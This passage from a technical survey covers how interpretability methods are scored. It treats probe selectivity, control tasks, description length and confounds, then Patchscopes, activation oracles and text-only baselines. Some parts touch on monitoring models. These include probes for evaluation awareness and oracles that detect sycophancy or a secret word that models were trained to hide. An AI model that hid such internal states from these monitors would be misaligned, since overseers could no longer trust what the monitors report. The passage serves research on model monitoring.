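3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has its random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train an identical probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real tags.

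The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

No grammatical knowledge helps with the control task. The probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag, and it can only guess at words that did not occur in training. Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer above the word vectors were:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
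|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 on the arbitrary ones. Its 97.3% on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score, because it could have reached a high score largely by memorising words. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably reduce it.

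Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network. Its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer, 31.4 on the second, and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are more accurate on the first layer because they can identify the word more easily there, and that the second layer may represent parts of speech at least as well.

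Control tasks suit labels attached to words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. One approach is to shuffle the labels in a way that preserves the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between activation and label. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

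Some researchers question whether a good probe should fail on control labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that much of knowing a language is memorising words, so it is odd to favour probes that memorise poorly. They add that a control task removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, because a word like "love" always gets the same control tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on arbitrary tags, although another of its tests had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. This conflict led the researchers to question whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. After all, an activation that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up its random tag. Low selectivity is best read as a warning that memorisation could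 explain the score, but it doesn't prove that it does.

### Why presence is the wrong question

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies to every probe. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between the label *T* and the activations *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activations, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model computes *R* from the text *S*, and processing can lose information but never add any, so *I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*). Because activations are long lists of real numbers, different texts almost certainly produce different activations. If they do, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the text from the activations, so *I*(*T*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*) as well, and the two quantities are equal.

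So the activations for a text contain as much information about any label as the text does. A perfect probe would do equally well on the first layer, the last layer and an untrained copy of the model, provided that different texts still gave different activations. Its accuracy would depend only on the language and the labels, so we would learn nothing about the model from it. The same holds for some labels about the model itself, because if a model always answers a prompt the same way, the prompt determines the answer.

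Probe scores differ between layers and models because real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues trained strong probes on a multilingual version of BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, and on fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. The probes reduced uncertainty about English parts of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits from context. In six of the eleven languages, BERT matched fastText or did worse. With perfect probes it could not have done worse, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The probes had too little training data to extract all the information in those activations. In practice, a probe measures how easily someone can extract a feature, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of that ease.

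### Measuring how easy extraction is

One definition limits who is doing the extracting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family *V* of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes, and define the usable information as

*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*_V(*T* | *R*) is the lowest average of −log₂ *p* that any predictor in the family can reach, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. *H*_V(*T*) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see the activations. If a yes-or-no label is yes half the time, *H*_V(*T*) is 1 bit. If the best probe always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, and the activations provide 0.85 usable bits.

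Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain message but is almost useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message makes that information usable.

For a smaller example, suppose an activation in a model that plays Othello contains two numbers. One is +1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The other is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Suppose also that all four combinations are equally common. The disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1, so the activation has 1 bit of mutual information with the disc's colour. But no weighted sum of the numbers predicts the colour better than chance, so a linear probe gets 0 usable bits. If a later layer multiplies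 the numbers and stores the product, a linear probe there gets the full bit. The layer adds no information about the board, so the probe's improvement comes from the layer's computation.

The text-only baseline has a counterpart in this framework. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a measure of the information that a representation provides beyond another variable. If that variable is a set of simple text features, the measure gives the number of bits of usable information that the activations add for a probe that already has those features.

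Voita and Titov measure ease by the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

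*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels of the next.

Suppose there are 400 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block always takes 100 bits. For an easy feature, the probe might give each correct label a probability of 0.9 after the first block, for a total of 146 bits. For a harder feature, the probability might be only 0.6 after 100 cases and reach 0.9 after 200, for a total of 204 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second message is longer because its probe needed more data to get there.

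In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length distinguished real part-of-speech tags from arbitrary ones more reliably than accuracy did. A large probe trained on ELMo's word vectors was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control tags, so its selectivity was negative. But the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the control tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. On part-of-speech tags, the trained and random layers differed by only 2.1 points of accuracy, but description length was about 50% greater for the random layer, at 294 kilobits against 192.

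Both measures still depend on the kind of probe, so a result should always name the kind used. Neither identifies the feature that the probe detects. If all the true statements in a dataset are short, a probe can easily learn to detect statement length instead of truth, and the description will still be short.

### When the probe reads something else

A confound is a property that goes together with the label in the data and that the probe may be reading instead. For example, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 questions that called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. But each type came from its own benchmark, with its own style and subject matter, and a probe for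 the benchmark was also 100% accurate.

Sahoo and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that was linearly predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format, but the test cannot establish this because benchmark and reasoning type coincide exactly. Removing one also removes the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the type of reasoning perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence for such a representation. Testing for one would require questions of different reasoning types in the same format.

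Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated two properties confounded in this way, a prompt's purpose and its layout. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers have often looked for it with probes trained on benchmark questions and user chats, which differ in both purpose and layout. Devbunova matched the two sets for length, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on combinations of purpose and layout that it had not seen. To get user requests in exam format, Devbunova had another language model rewrite them, for instance as multiple-choice questions. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four combinations. The table shows how often each probe at layer 24 classified a prompt as an evaluation.

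| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test material | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe followed the layout almost perfectly. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had practically no effect, so the probe was responding to the template. Some rewritten questions accidentally included answers from the rewriting model, which partly hid the problem. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites.

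The second probe's apparent success may not mean that it detects evaluation, because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. The conversational test prompts were all opening lines from a single dialogue benchmark, so a probe could reach 100% accuracy by recognising how those lines differ from user requests. Testing the second probe on a fifth source, kept out of training, would be a better check.

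A probe's results can depend on the wording used to build it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared directions for evaluation awareness built from different framings of the same concept and found them far less similar to each other than two directions built from one framing on separate halves of the data. Different prompts also ranked the studied models differently. Averaging over several prompts can fix such a ranking, but adding test items cannot, because the disagreement comes from the prompts.

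### New data of a different form

The last check is to freeze the probe and test it on data that differ from the training data in a known way. This test catches confounds that nobody thought of, as long as the new data do not share them.

Results vary with the kind of change. The truth probe for medical statements in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* largely kept its performance when the style or the medical specialty changed. On statements from a different collection, its AUROC fell by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in another, and question format did not explain the larger drop. The probe had therefore learned something about how its original collection was put together. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe that detects when a model has mixed up which details in its prompt belong together was more robust. In all six models,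 the frozen probe was a better predictor than the model's own confidence whether the test changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material, with an average lead of 0.100. When the test combined two changes, the probe was still better in five of the six models.

A probe can fail on new data even when the model still has the feature there. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's output is correct. They often failed on new kinds of task, especially ones with long answers, yet probes trained afresh on each dataset still did well. The activations still contained information about correctness, but they related to the label differently. When a frozen probe fails, the next step is therefore to train a new one on the new data. If the new probe works, the feature is decodable on both datasets, but the first probe's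 direction doesn't generalize, so it isn't a reliable detector elsewhere.

### How much of an activation a feature takes up

Even if a probe passes all of these checks with 95% accuracy, the feature may not be a prominent part of what the model represents. It is not necessarily more prominent than a feature whose probe reaches only 70%, either. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first has a variance of 99 and is unrelated to the feature. The second has a variance of 1 and depends only on the feature. A probe can read the feature perfectly from the second number, although the feature accounts for only 1% of the activation's variance.

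Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this share by turning the probe around. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from a set of known features. Its error is the unexplained variance:

UV = (squared error of the prediction) / (total squared deviation from the average activation) = 1 − R²

They then leave out one feature, fit the regression again and see how much UV rises. The rise is the feature's contribution beyond what the remaining features explain. If two features overlap, as word identity and part of speech do, leaving out one that only duplicates the other does not raise UV.

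Their clearest results come from wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But in the encoding probe, leaving out either the speech sounds or acoustic properties such as pitch raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did, at every layer. So the speaker was easier to decode than the speech sound but accounted for less of the variance in the activations.

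Shen and colleagues also trained a version of the model to recognise speakers. In its top layers, UV rose almost to 1 when they left out the speaker, so speaker identity accounted for nearly everything their features could explain. Leaving out the speech sounds made hardly any difference there, even though an ordinary probe could still identify the sounds with accuracy well above the baseline. The method also helps to test whether probes for grammar merely recognise words. In BERT, grammatical features improved the prediction of activations even when the regression already had a vector for each word, though the word vectors contributed more.

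These contributions depend on which features the researchers include and how they encode them. A feature described by hundreds of numbers has more chances to explain variance than one described by a single label, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking features. Their regression is also linear, so it would miss nonlinear relations. A feature that accounts for 1% of the variance may still determine the model's answer if later layers use that 1%.

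## How accuracy is computed when a language model reads the activation

A probe can only choose among the labels in its training data. To use a probe to find which city a model takes to be a country's largest, researchers need labelled examples of every city that might be the answer. A verbalizer answers in words, so it has no fixed list of labels, but its answers are harder to score. It can also give a correct answer from its own knowledge of the world rather than from the activation, a problem that probes hardly have.

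### Reading one activation with Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used the studied model itself as the verbalizer, with no extra training. *SelfIE* (2024) put forward a closely related method at about the same time. Patchscopes needs two runs of the model. To extract the largest city of the United States, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on a text that mentions the United States and copy the activation at the token "States" after one layer, the source layer.
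2. They start a second run on the prompt "The largest city in x", where "x" is only a placeholder.
3. At one layer of the second run, the target layer, they replace the activation of "x" with the copied one.
4. They let the model continue from there and generate up to 20 tokens.
5. They count the reading as correct if "New York City" appears in those tokens.

The second run's input does not include the first text, so any information specific to that text must come from the copied activation. But the activation may identify only the United States, and the layers after the target layer may then supply "New York City", as they would if the prompt had named the country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information. A correct answer therefore shows that the remaining layers can produce the city from the activation, but not that the activation stores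 the city.

The open vocabulary is useful when nobody knows the possible answers in advance. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, to describe the activation at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". From layers 1 and 2 it described a country in the United Kingdom, from layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and from layer 6 Diana herself. A probe could have shown this progression only if its labels had included all three.

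### The scoring rule

The results table in *Patchscopes* reports "feature extraction accuracy". For *N* cases and *L* source layers, it is

accuracy = (1/(*L* × *N*)) Σ *c*(*i*, ℓ)

where the sum runs over all cases *i* and source layers ℓ. The value of *c*(*i*, ℓ) is 1 if the correct answer appears within 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, and 0 otherwise. The rule thus averages over source layers but takes the best result over target layers, separately for each case. Averaging makes the figure lower than it would be at the best source layer, while the choice of the best target layer makes it higher.

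Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They started with 33 tasks, one for each kind of fact, and kept only the cases in which GPT-J answered correctly when the second prompt contained the subject's actual name. They also dropped tasks with fewer than 15 cases, which left 12 tasks and 1,453 cases.

This filter is reasonable, because if GPT-J cannot name a company's CEO, we learn nothing about the method from a failure to extract the name. But it also means that GPT-J had already named every CEO in the test, so an accuracy of 47.8% on company CEOs does not mean that it can name only about half of them. A text-only baseline, which would give GPT-J the company's name instead of the activation, would score 100% by construction. The experiment can show how much of this accuracy remains when a single activation replaces the name, but not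 that the activation provides anything beyond the name.

### Why the comparison with a probe is uneven

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with a logistic regression probe at each layer. These are seven of the twelve tasks, with accuracy averaged over source layers:

| Task | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Food from a country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
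| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

Patchscopes was significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve tasks and significantly worse on one, naming the category of an object. The gaps were largest on tasks with many possible answers, where the probe had little chance of answering correctly. A probe cannot name a CEO who does not appear in its training data, however clearly the activation identifies the company. Six of the tasks had fewer than 40 cases, and three-fold cross-validation used only two thirds of those for training. The probe scored exactly 0% at every layer on some tasks that Ghandeharioun and colleagues left out of the main comparison. One of these was naming capital cities, on which Patchscopes scored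 61.6%. Almost every capital belongs to just one country, so the probe was probably tested on capitals missing from its training data.

GPT-J, by contrast, had learned these names from its training text. The 5.0% therefore mostly reflects how little a probe can learn from so few examples, so it is poor evidence that the CEO's identity is hard to read from the activation. Patchscopes also had one attempt per target layer in each case, while the probe had only one attempt in total.

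The very small *p*-values also overstate the evidence. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the difference between the two methods by comparing them layer by layer, but the layers share the same cases and have similar activations, so they are far from independent observations.

### How extra attempts raise the score

Suppose a verbalizer has a 5% chance of hitting the right answer by luck at any one target layer. If the 28 layers of GPT-J were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be

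1 − 0.95²⁸ = 76%

In practice, neighbouring target layers tend to produce similar text, so the inflation is smaller. If every layer produced the same answer, the chance would stay at 5%. A model is also unlikely to name the right CEO by luck, even in 28 attempts, but it may well mention the right phase of a substance, because there are few phases. The 47.8% on CEOs is therefore less suspect than the 91.9% on phases.

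In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of luck directly. They applied Patchscopes to Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented people whose tastes they had assigned at random. Patchscopes gave the right favourite sport in 24% of cases and the right favourite board game in 27%. They then asked a Llama model each question 32 times without any activations, once for each layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a case as correct if any answer was right. These repeated guesses scored 19% on both sports and board games. Most of what looked like extraction could therefore have come from guessing repeatedly among a few popular answers.

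Their other results show how much the score depends on the rule. On six kinds of fact from the *Patchscopes* experiments, Llama's average accuracy was 0.38 with the any-layer rule, but about 0.10 when they copied from layer 15 alone and inserted at a single target layer. Part of this drop may come from the choice of layers, because Patchscopes works better with some pairs of layers than others. For example, late target layers work poorly because the early layers have already processed "x" as an ordinary letter. In one of Ghandeharioun and colleagues' examples, Vicuna described Paris Hilton correctly at layers 5 and 6, but by layer 10 it wrote that "x is a placeholder".

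*Patchscopes* uses an even more generous version of the rule in a test of two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. The method answered 50% of 46 questions correctly, compared with 19.6% when Vicuna 13B answered normally. But the method got credit for a question if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. Vicuna has 40 layers, so the method had up to 1,600 attempts at each question, while Vicuna had only one when answering normally.

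Searching for the answer anywhere in the output can also produce false hits. Millicent Li and colleagues found one case in which the "correct" answer was only part of a longer, unrelated word. When they reran Patchscopes one job after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average score for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49. A difference of a few points between two such scores therefore means little.

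A fairer procedure is to choose the target layer using validation data and score one answer per case. If researchers keep the any-layer rule, they should give the same number of attempts to a baseline without access to the activations.

### Verbalizers trained for the task

Patchscopes replaces one of a model's own activations with another, which the model was not trained to handle. LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the training data consist of activations, questions about them and reference answers. Another language model writes the questions, the answers and the prompts that produce the activations, such as the instruction to evoke triumphant hubris mentioned earlier. Training then adjusts a copy of the studied model until it gives the reference answers when it receives the activations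 and questions.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this to about a million training examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions a model received. Others are yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the largest group, the verbalizer has to predict between 1 and 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Any text can supply these examples, so nobody has to write answers.

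An activation oracle, as they call such a verbalizer, receives a prompt with the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation *v* to the placeholder's own activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it. This lets one oracle read activations from different layers, even when their typical lengths differ widely. But *v* and 2*v* give the same result, so the oracle gets no information about how large an activation was overall.

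### Scoring an answer in words

The way to score a trained verbalizer depends on the question. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can use ordinary accuracy. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle trained with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe scored 92.5% on identifying languages, 85.3% on identifying news topics and 84.1% on telling singular from plural. None of these tasks was in its training data, and chance was 50%.

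Accuracy can also make an oracle look worse than it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an oracle could tell when a model was being sycophantic, meaning that it was telling the user what they wanted to hear. The oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, because it answered "No" to nearly everything. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases than in the others, so its AUROC was 0.83. The oracle ranked the cases well but used a bad cut-off, as did some of the probes described earlier.

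When the answer is a single word, researchers can check whether the output contains it. Karvonen and colleagues did this with 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Their oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Such a hit rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same word appears when it is not the answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, each studied model had its own target word, and a hit meant that any of four sampled descriptions contained it. The hit rate for "book" was unusually high, but "book" also appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other target words, so many of those hits were uninformative.

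Bauer and colleagues used repeated samples in the opposite way, to make the test stricter. Their oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. They then took ten samples per case and accepted an answer only if at least eight were the same. This left an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. The filter removed most errors, but also more than half of the correct answers. It is useful for someone who needs to act on individual answers and can accept getting none in most cases.

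Longer answers need a judge who can recognise two kinds of failure. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about Carl Reiner hosting a directors' awards ceremony on 9 March 2002. A verbalizer's answer might mention only that an award ceremony took place, which is true but leaves out almost everything, or it might be fluent but name the wrong host.

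Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on activations from the last token of texts of up to 64 tokens. They asked one question about the gist of each text and one about a detail, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B as the studied model, the two trained methods, an activation oracle (0.423) and LatentQA (0.475), scored much higher than the two untrained ones, Patchscopes (0.027) and SelfIE (0.120).

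The paper's own method scored 0.608. It first reconstructs the original text from the activation, and a separate model then answers the questions from that reconstruction, so a reader can see where an error arose. Some of the method's lead may come from the scoring, because the judge also supplied the rewards used to train the method. Repeated phrases made up most of the text in 28% of the reconstructions.

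### Getting the same score without activations

Questions about the original text have a weakness as tests of interpretability. Researchers already have that text, and they use activations to learn something about the model. Millicent Li and colleagues therefore gave the six kinds of fact to a text-only baseline, here the same model with the original text and the question. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

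| Task | Trained verbalizer (LatentQA) | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, the trained verbalizer did no better than a model that only read the text, and Patchscopes did much worse. With Ministral-8B, a similar-sized model from Mistral, the averages were 0.61 for the trained verbalizer, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for the text-only baseline. On the two athlete tasks, the trained Llama verbalizer was significantly better than the text-only baseline. The baseline tended to give long answers and only the first 20 tokens counted, so the difference could be due to answer style.

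The verbalizers needed the activations to learn which country or athlete the question was about. But the result means that they could reach these scores by reading only the subject's name from the activations and then answering from memory. The 0.64 is therefore not evidence that the studied model had retrieved the currency when it read the country's name.

### Recovering the text from the activations

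To test whether the verbalizers could work this way, Millicent Li and colleagues used 8.8 million web passages to train separate models to reconstruct a text from its activations. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and goes up to 100. Reconstruction from the activations of all tokens at layer 15 of Llama was almost perfect, with a BLEU of 95. Reconstruction from a single activation scored only 6 or 13, depending on the model that did the reconstructing. These single-activation reconstructions often kept the general sense but lost the details. For example, a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

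They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. With text reconstructed from all the activations, its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer's. So when a verbalizer receives every activation of a short text, the activations are nearly as good as a copy of the text. With text reconstructed from single activations, this method matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks. It failed on constellations, scoring at most 0.09 compared with 0.28 for Patchscopes, although Patchscopes still benefited from the any-layer rule.

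Reconstruction is a possible explanation of the verbalizers' scores. The experiment does not show that verbalizers actually reconstruct the text internally before they answer.

### When the two models know different things

A better test uses facts that the studied model knows and the verbalizer does not. Millicent Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the studied model on 500 biographies and interviews per person and left the verbalizer untrained on these people. They did this in three versions:

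- In the first, the facts fitted the names. Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket.
- In the second, they shuffled the facts, so that Aziz came from France and liked skiing.
- In the third, names and facts were all invented, with countries such as Veloria and sports such as Zephyrball.

The trained Llama verbalizer scored 72% on home countries in the first version but 3% in the second, where names no longer gave away the answer. In the third, both it and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, although the studied model could itself produce 50% to 92% of the invented facts, depending on the attribute.

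A further check makes the reason fairly clear. The researchers marked the verbalizer's answers about the model trained on shuffled facts against the original facts, and the verbalizer now scored 94% on home countries. It was reporting where someone called Mohammad Aziz would typically come from, while the model it was supposed to be reading had learned that he came from France.

They also reversed the difference in knowledge. In a larger invented world, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, they trained both models on the facts but tested on people the verbalizer had not seen. The trained verbalizer averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. They then used a studied model that had no knowledge of the invented world, so a faithful reader should have found nothing, but the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. Because the scores did not fall when the studied model lacked this knowledge,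 they cannot be a measure of it.

The zeros in the third version are harder to interpret than the 94%. A verbalizer can only read what is in the activation, and a model that can answer a question about a fact may not have retrieved that fact by the time it has processed the person's name. In the larger invented world, linear probes reached accuracies of only 0.18 to 0.38, so the facts may have been hard for any method to extract. Millicent Li and colleagues studied only models of about 8 billion parameters, and they do not claim verbalizers are useless. Their experiments show that a verbalizer's existing knowledge can override what the activation contains, and that the usual benchmarks cannot detect this.

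### Replies and later benchmarks

In response, Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test, using 100 people. The studied model read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle answered open questions about the person. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full activation oracle. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%, but adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference there. Karvonen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be low partly because the studied models did not store the facts very robustly. The models could state over 80% of the facts in response to open questions but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

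An oracle that does better than its untrained version on shuffled facts is using information that is not in the text. The secret-word test also supports this, because the prompts did not contain the word. But 14% is far from dependable, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess without showing doubt.

Later benchmarks try to make the text less useful. For their training questions, Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from only the first part, and asked it about the second. One check in their test suite, AObench, gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier texts. If its answers do not change, it is probably relying on the tokens alone. The check keeps the most obvious clue constant, although the activations may still reveal the earlier text.

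Another AObench task is to explain why a model is about to backtrack in the middle of its reasoning. On a five-point scale, an oracle scored 1.26 when given the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than the studied model's score with the full text. Millicent Li's work calls for this kind of comparison. Bauer and colleagues give two reasons for caution. In one early trial, a model they trained on the text without activations performed about as well as the oracle, though they do not consider that trial strong evidence. And when they trained both oracles and linear probes on narrow tasks, the oracles could match the probes but never clearly beat them.

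*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) chooses as targets the intermediate concepts a model needs to reach an answer. For instance, to complete "The currency of the country whose capital is Quito is", a model has to get from Quito to Ecuador, and the verbalizer would have to name Ecuador. This test is more informative than asking about a word in the prompt, but it still needs a text-only baseline, because a verbalizer that recovered "Quito" could work out the country itself.

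Results also depend on how the question is asked. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave an activation oracle one general request instead of a question tailored to each task. Readers of its answers were somewhat worse at picking out the true account of an activation than readers of descriptions by a natural language autoencoder, a verbalizer trained by having a second network rebuild the activation from its words. The two descriptions of the same activation shared only a minority of their concepts. Millicent Li and colleagues found that rewording a question could change results, and one harmless paraphrase lowered the result on a single task by up to 60%. When the question suggested a wrong answer, the trained verbalizer often gave that answer.

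A feature may be present in the activation even when the answer about it is wrong or missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts. If a probe finds a feature that the verbalizer does not mention, the error is probably in the verbalizer.

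### When the model reads its own activation

In Patchscopes, the same weights produce the activation and describe it. This doesn't show that the model is explaining itself, because an outside model can read activations just as well with suitable training. Sharing weights does help in practice. An activation from Llama is already in a format that Llama's later layers can process, so no training is necessary. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was 0.00, compared with 0.79 when Llama read its own. They say their training may have been inadequate, and results from Zhao and colleagues, who used a reconstruction method, suggest that it was. With that method, Qwen3-4B, which is from another company and has half as many parameters as Llama, scored 0.624 on Llama's activations, slightly more than the 0.608 Llama scored on its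 own.

Even without that result, reading an activation in this way would not be self-examination. The experimenter chooses an activation, copies it from one run and inserts it into another, where it takes the place of a word in the prompt. If the experimenter inserts the activation of "Ecuador" into "The currency of x is" and the model writes "the dollar", this is a statement about Ecuador, and the model would have written the same if the prompt had named the country. The model did not have to detect anything about its own state, and in the original run it might have been unable to say what that activation represented.

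The case for self-examination is weaker still for trained verbalizers, because training changes the copy's weights. Karvonen and colleagues even used an oracle trained on one model to read other versions of that model. A high score for any of these methods shows that a powerful reader can decode the feature. To show that a model has an advantage in reading its own activations, researchers would have to compare it with an outside model given the same training and activations, as some have done with models trained to explain their own features.

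## How to score features and descriptions found without labels

Researchers train probes, and most verbalizers, on cases with known answers, so these methods only cover questions that someone thought to ask. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders are trained without such answers, by learning to turn an activation into something more readable and then rebuild the activation from it. This can reveal features that nobody was looking for, but researchers then have no known answers to score the results against.

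### How a sparse autoencoder breaks up an activation

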